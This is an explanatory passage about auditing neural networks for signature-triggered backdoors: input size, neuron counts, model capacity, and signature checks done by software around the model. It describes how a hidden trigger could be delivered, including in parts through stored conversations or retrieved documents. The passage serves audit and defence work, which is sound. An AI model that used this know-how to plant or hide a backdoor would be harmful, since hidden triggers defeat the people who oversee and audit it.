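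The number of input bits is the firmest criterion. A network can't verify signatures in a scheme if its input is too small to hold one. For 128 bits of security, a signature needs at least 128 bits, because an attacker could forge a shorter one by trying every possible value in fewer than 2^128 attempts. A classifier that takes 20 yes-or-no answers has only about a million possible inputs, so the auditor can test them all.

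For larger inputs, whether a signature fits depends on the scheme. GPT-2 Large's input is too small for an ML-DSA-44 signature, but a signature in Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, is only 64 bytes long according to MetaMUI's *Post-Quantum Signature*. The auditor has to count everything that can reach the network, including stored conversations and retrieved documents, because a long signature could arrive in parts. A single input, such as a pixel or token, can also carry several bits.

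A shortage of layers or neurons is usually weaker evidence. The proofs rule out only very small networks, such as a single gate or a network with ten gates in its first layer. For anything larger, the auditor has to compare the network with the best published circuits. A network with a thousandth as many neurons as the smallest known design is almost certainly too small to verify signatures. One with half as many might be large enough, since a builder can use fewer neurons by adding layers, and nobody has tried very hard to make these circuits small.

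The fact that a network is large enough to hold a signature check is not evidence that it contains one. Llama 3.1 8B has room for many computations that nobody has put into it, and tampering with a model doesn't change how much room it has. Training is very unlikely to produce a signature check by accident, so the auditor learns more from finding out who could edit the weights than from measuring the model's size.

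Even if a network is too small to verify signatures, the system around it may still do so. Ordinary software can check a signature before the input reaches the network or after the output leaves it, which takes far less computation than using neurons. Pornin measured about 82,000 processor cycles for a Falcon-512 verification, and the reference implementation on Falcon's website verifies almost 28,000 signatures per second on a desktop computer.
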